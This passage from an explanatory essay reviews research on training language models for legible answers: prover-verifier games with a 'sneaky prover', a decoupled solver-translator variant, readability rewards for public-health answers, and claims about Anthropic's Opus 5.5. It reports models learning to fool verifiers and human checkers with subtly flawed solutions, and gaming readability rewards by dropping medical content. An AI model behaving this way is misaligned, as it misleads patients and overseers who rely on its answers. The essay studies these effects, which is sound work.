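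Without the sneaky prover, the verifier might learn to give high scores to any solution with neat steps and a confident ending. The helpful prover could then raise its score by copying those features without making its reasoning easier to check. The verifier learns from the sneaky prover's solutions that wrong solutions can have those features too.

The researchers divided the problems into two halves, one for each model, and trained the models in rounds:

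1. The verifier sees right and wrong solutions to the same problem and learns to score the right ones higher.
2. The prover practises in both roles, and reinforcement learning rewards it according to its role and the verifier's score.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training material, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. Both models then go back to their original state for the next round.

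The models start afresh each round, so only the verifier's training material changes. As that material comes to include subtler mistakes, the verifier improves. The sneaky prover then needs more training to fool it, and the helpful prover's reward depends on better judgments.

### How the reward works

The reward depends on how each solution's score compares with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. Any solution at or below the average loses one point, whether it is right or wrong. A solution above the average gains the difference between its score and the average if it suits the prover's role, and loses that amount if it doesn't. Here are four invented solutions with an average score of 1.

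| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and easy to follow | 2.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Right but hard to follow | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong but convincing | 1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Obviously wrong | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover gets the highest reward for a solution that is both correct and easy to follow. But it gets a lower reward for a correct solution that is hard to follow than for a wrong one that is slightly more convincing than average. Kirchner and colleagues prioritized convincing the verifier over correctness because training worked better that way.

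The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first for the helpful prover. Under that reward, the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool from round to round. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning anything about mistakes in the reasoning.

Kirchner and colleagues also prove a theorem about an idealised version of the game, in which the prover can write anything. In the game's stable outcome, the helpful prover's solutions are all correct, and the verifier accepts all of them and rejects every wrong solution. Real models don't meet these assumptions, and the reward that worked best in practice differs from the one in the theorem.

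### Legible solutions, but fewer correct ones

The contractors who had judged the correctness-only solutions also judged the helpful prover's, again with 45 seconds for each. Their judgements became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they could check the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could check the original model's, and the helpful prover solved far more problems than the original model.

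The model trained to be clear solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60 percent accuracy for the first and 80 percent for the second. This loss of accuracy, called the legibility tax, is therefore 20 percentage points.

The result also depended on the size of the verifier, measured by the computing power used to pretrain it.

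| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, a weak prover and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Similar progress across the whole range |
| Equal | A strong prover but poor legibility |

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all, and that the sneaky prover may more easily predict which mistakes will get past a verifier of its own size. They add that poorly chosen training settings could also be the cause. They were surprised that solutions a small model could check were also easier for people to check. If that holds more widely, developers could train for legibility without paying people to read every solution.

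The method has been tested only on school mathematics, though, and it needs problems with known answers. A developer couldn't use it directly on a question such as whether to pay off part of a mortgage, and would have to hope that the habits a model learned on mathematics carried over to such questions.

### Why the game cost accuracy

Several features of the experiment could have made the accuracy gap larger than it had to be. The helpful and sneaky provers were the same model given different prompts, so learning to write wrong solutions may have interfered with learning to write right ones. Kirchner and colleagues think this may be why the helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round. Rewarding convincing solutions more highly may also have lowered accuracy somewhat. The helpful prover was still improving in later rounds, so more training might have narrowed the gap.

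The game may also look better than it should, because the researchers compared it with a model they had trained for correctness until its solutions were unintelligible. Stopping that training earlier might have produced a less accurate but more legible model. The researchers acknowledge this, but say they know of no principled way to decide when to stop.

Kirchner and colleagues put more weight on the prover having to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. They suggest letting one model reason in any form and training another to turn the result into a clear solution.

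### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kim and Lee tried this in 2026. They first trained a solver, a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, only to get correct answers on school mathematics problems. They then left the solver unchanged and trained a translator, starting from the same Llama 2 model. The translator receives the problem and the solver's solution, and rewrites the solution so that a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters can check it.

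The translator also has two roles. The faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer and present it convincingly. The sneaky translator has to argue convincingly for a wrong answer, so Kim and Lee give it the right answer to avoid. They call this a decoupled game because the translator doesn't have to solve the problem. They compared it with their own version of the ordinary game on 1,024 new problems.

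| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The ordinary game had a legibility tax of almost 35 points, and the decoupled game had practically none. But the decoupled game's accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so its accuracy was bound to be about the same as the solver's. A translator that copied the solver's text word for word would have scored 57.0 percent.

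Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to follow, which is the important question. They print sample solutions and report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured as training went on. In the second round, the sneaky translator also needed more training to fool the verifier. These results are encouraging, but the Navy's experiments with simplified texts are a reason not to assume that tidier writing helps readers.

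Kim and Lee point out that the comparison with the ordinary game also has a weakness. The prover in that game had to write its solution without reasoning first, which may be another main cause of its low score. The decoupled game might have done better mostly because its solver could reason before answering.

Today's reasoning models can already work through a problem in their traces before they write an answer, so each is rather like a solver and a translator in one. If the loss of accuracy comes from making one text both solve the problem and explain the solution, a developer who rewards clarity only in the final answer may be able to avoid most of it.

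Rewarding models for more than correctness didn't lower accuracy in Damani and colleagues' experiment with code repairs or in Yu and colleagues' experiment with puzzles. Neither group tested explanations on people.

### Rewarding plain words

A solution can be easy to check and still use words that a patient doesn't know. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) rewarded plain wording more directly. *RephQA*, the first version of their paper on the RepQA benchmark of public health questions, tested four ways of getting plainer answers from three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and BioMistral 7B, which has extra medical training.

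Two of the methods were prompts. One was an instruction to write at a sixth-grade reading level without medical jargon. The other used chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason step by step.

The other two methods used reinforcement learning on 36,060 public health questions. Both gave higher rewards to answers with a reading grade near 6 and few medical terms. One used the standard GRPO algorithm, which gives every token in an answer the same share of the credit or blame. The other used the researchers' own variant, token-adapted GRPO, which puts more of the blame on the medical terms.

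Suppose a ten-token answer gets a reward of −0.7 because it contains "hypoxia", which counts as one token here. Standard GRPO assigns −0.7 to every token. If medical terms have five times the weight of other tokens, the adapted version assigns −2.5 to "hypoxia" and −0.5 to each of the other nine. The average is still −0.7, but training discourages the medical term much more than the other words.

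The table gives averages over all 533 test questions, with accuracy measured as in the main benchmark.

| Method | Llama: grade | Llama: accuracy | Qwen: grade | Qwen: accuracy | BioMistral: grade | BioMistral: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 76% | 9.1 | 85% | 9.8 | 72% |
| Simple prompt | 6.0 | 78% | 4.4 | 74% | 6.5 | 75% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 9.6 | 79% | 5.5 | 76% | 7.4 | 72% |
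| Standard GRPO | 5.6 | 74% | 5.8 | 79% | 4.6 | 73% |
| Token-adapted GRPO | 5.8 | 71% | 5.4 | 80% | 4.7 | 69% |

The simple prompt made Llama's and BioMistral's answers two to three grade levels easier to read and slightly more accurate. Qwen's accuracy fell by more than ten points, but its answers were also much simpler than the prompt required. After either kind of training, Qwen's answers were closer to grade 6, and it recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Some of the loss may therefore have come from making the answers simpler than required.

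Chain-of-thought prompting made the text harder to read than the simple prompt did in all three models, with more medical terms and no consistent gain in accuracy. These were ordinary small models following a prompt, so the result is weak evidence that reasoning training makes answers harder to read.

Standard GRPO lowered Qwen's accuracy by about five points. Llama's and BioMistral's accuracy changed by less than two points, in opposite directions, which could easily be chance. Token-adapted GRPO lowered the accuracy of all three models by 3 to 5 points. It also removed far more of the medical terms than standard GRPO did. In Llama's answers, for instance, medical terms fell from 5.1 percent of words to 1.9 percent, compared with 3.7 percent after standard GRPO.

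### Why the paper's conclusion changed

The first version of the paper said that training with readability rewards improved readability "while maintaining accuracy". The second version, titled *RepQA*, says accuracy often fell. The scores are the same in both versions, but the second makes a different comparison.

The first version's evidence for its claim was that standard and token-adapted GRPO differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percent. That figure compares two trained models, so it can't show whether either lost accuracy during training. It also seems to fit only Qwen, since the token-adapted versions of Llama and BioMistral were 3 to 4 points less accurate than the standard ones.

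In the second version, Qiu and colleagues compare the trained models with the originals and find the largest losses in accuracy on questions asking for advice or facts. With token-adapted GRPO, Qwen's accuracy fell from 85.5 to 75.5 percent on advice questions, but only from 92.5 to 91.0 percent on definitions. The scores support this conclusion better than the one in the first version.

The loss doesn't prove that plain answers have to be less accurate, because it may come from how the model was rewarded. The first version lists accuracy as one of three reward signals, while the second describes a reward for the reading grade and the share of medical terms, with a check for trivial answers. If the second description is complete, training did little to preserve the content of an answer, so some loss isn't surprising.

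### How a model can game the reward

Qiu and colleagues give two examples of what disappeared. After training, a model named only craving when it described alcohol use disorder. In an answer about cholesterol drugs, it kept the best-known kind, statins, and merged the others into a single vague sentence. An invented answer shows why this would earn a good readability score:

> Statins can lower your cholesterol. There are also some other drugs that your doctor can tell you about.

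The answer's Flesch-Kincaid grade is 5.6, close to the target of 6, and it contains hardly any medical terms. But a patient who can't take statins learns nothing from it about the alternatives. A better answer might mention "ezetimibe, a tablet that stops your gut absorbing some of the cholesterol in food". The patient could then recognise the name on a prescription. But a reward for using as few medical terms as possible would penalise "ezetimibe", even though the sentence explains it.

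Rewarding legibility has a different weakness, because a solution can convince a checker without being right. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by rewarding a prover for the verifier's score, whether or not its answers were correct. They ran each round until the prover's accuracy fell below 20 percent, then added its solutions to the verifier's training data. In later rounds, the prover generally took longer to find wrong solutions that scored well. But contractors were no better at judging solutions from later rounds than from earlier ones, though this was a pilot study with design flaws.

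This experiment resembles ordinary RLHF, with the verifier in place of the reward model. If raters prefer clear answers, the reward model may learn to give higher scores to writing that sounds clear, and the assistant can then learn to sound clear even when it's wrong.

The sneaky prover's solutions also became harder for people to catch. Early ones often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to have one small flaw in otherwise sound working. When GPT-4 rated short portions of each solution, the average rating rose over the rounds, but the worst portion was still rated very low. In another flawed pilot study, contractors caught fewer of the later sneaky solutions. So the game produced a model that explains right answers well but could also explain wrong answers persuasively when prompted to.

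The decoupled game could cause this problem even if nobody asks for it, because the faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer, and the solver was wrong on 43 percent of the test problems. Kim and Lee's reward takes two points from any faithful translation that scores below average. If the solver's answer is wrong, a translation that scores above average loses only its margin above the average, which is always less than two points in a group of four translations. The translator therefore does better by making a wrong answer look slightly more convincing than average than by letting it look doubtful. For a homeowner or a patient, a clear explanation of a wrong answer may be worse than a muddled one, which might prompt them to ask someone else.

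A larger verifier is harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack the verifiers from the main game. After the first round, none of them fooled a verifier one-hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. A verifier one-thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fifth round. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because a smaller verifier may be a better stand-in for a non-expert reader but is easier to fool.

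### Clearer and more capable products

In September 2026 Anthropic released two models that it described as clearer and more capable than the ones they replaced. *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged users' concern about how Opus 5 communicated and said that Opus 5.5 was better. One early tester, a software engineer at Ramp, wrote that "verbose, hard-to-follow output" had been their biggest frustration with leading models and that Opus 5.5 fixed it.

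Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, says that the model explains its code changes in plain language and reports plainly what it did, what it found and what it needs from the user. The company's safety report on the model, *System Card* (2026), lists gains over Opus 5 in coding and in mathematical and scientific reasoning.

The smaller Sonnet 5.5 followed six days later. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), it too writes more clearly than the previous generation. It scored 70.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, up from 10.3 percent for Sonnet 5.

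Anthropic has an interest in saying this, and it chose which testers to quote. Oberoi quotes two testers on the writing, both engineers, so their comments don't show whether a patient or a pupil would find the answers clearer. But the claim about Opus 5.5 has independent support from Clark and colleagues, who found fewer difficult constructions in its writing than in Opus 5's.

OpenAI has been more cautious about its GPT-6 models, which Altman said in November still needed work. GPT-6 Astra's word choice also became less like people's, while Opus 5.5's became more like it, so a more capable model's word choice can evidently move in either direction.

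Anthropic's models also became clearer while using fewer tokens for the same work. The drop in tokens may not have come from the prose, because Opus 5.5 takes fewer steps than Opus 5 on long coding tasks, according to Anthropic's guide.

People who moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 got better reasoning and clearer writing at once, so for them the third premise was false in practice. We would expect this if developers had been neglecting the writing.

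Training for clarity may still have lowered accuracy. In the invented table at the start of this section, the version trained for both goals beat the original in both columns but scored 15 points lower in accuracy than the same new model without any work on its writing. Opus 5 corresponds to the original and Opus 5.5 to the version trained for both goals, but the third version isn't on sale. Suppose that Sonnet 5.5 would have scored 74 percent on Terminal-Bench without the work on its writing. That work would then have lowered its score by 3.4 points, a loss that would be easy to miss next to a rise of 60.

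Coding tests could also miss the kind of damage that Qiu and colleagues found. A model that had learned to leave the other cholesterol drugs out of its answers would still fix bugs as well as before. Any measurement of the loss in accuracy would therefore have to include both medical questions and code.
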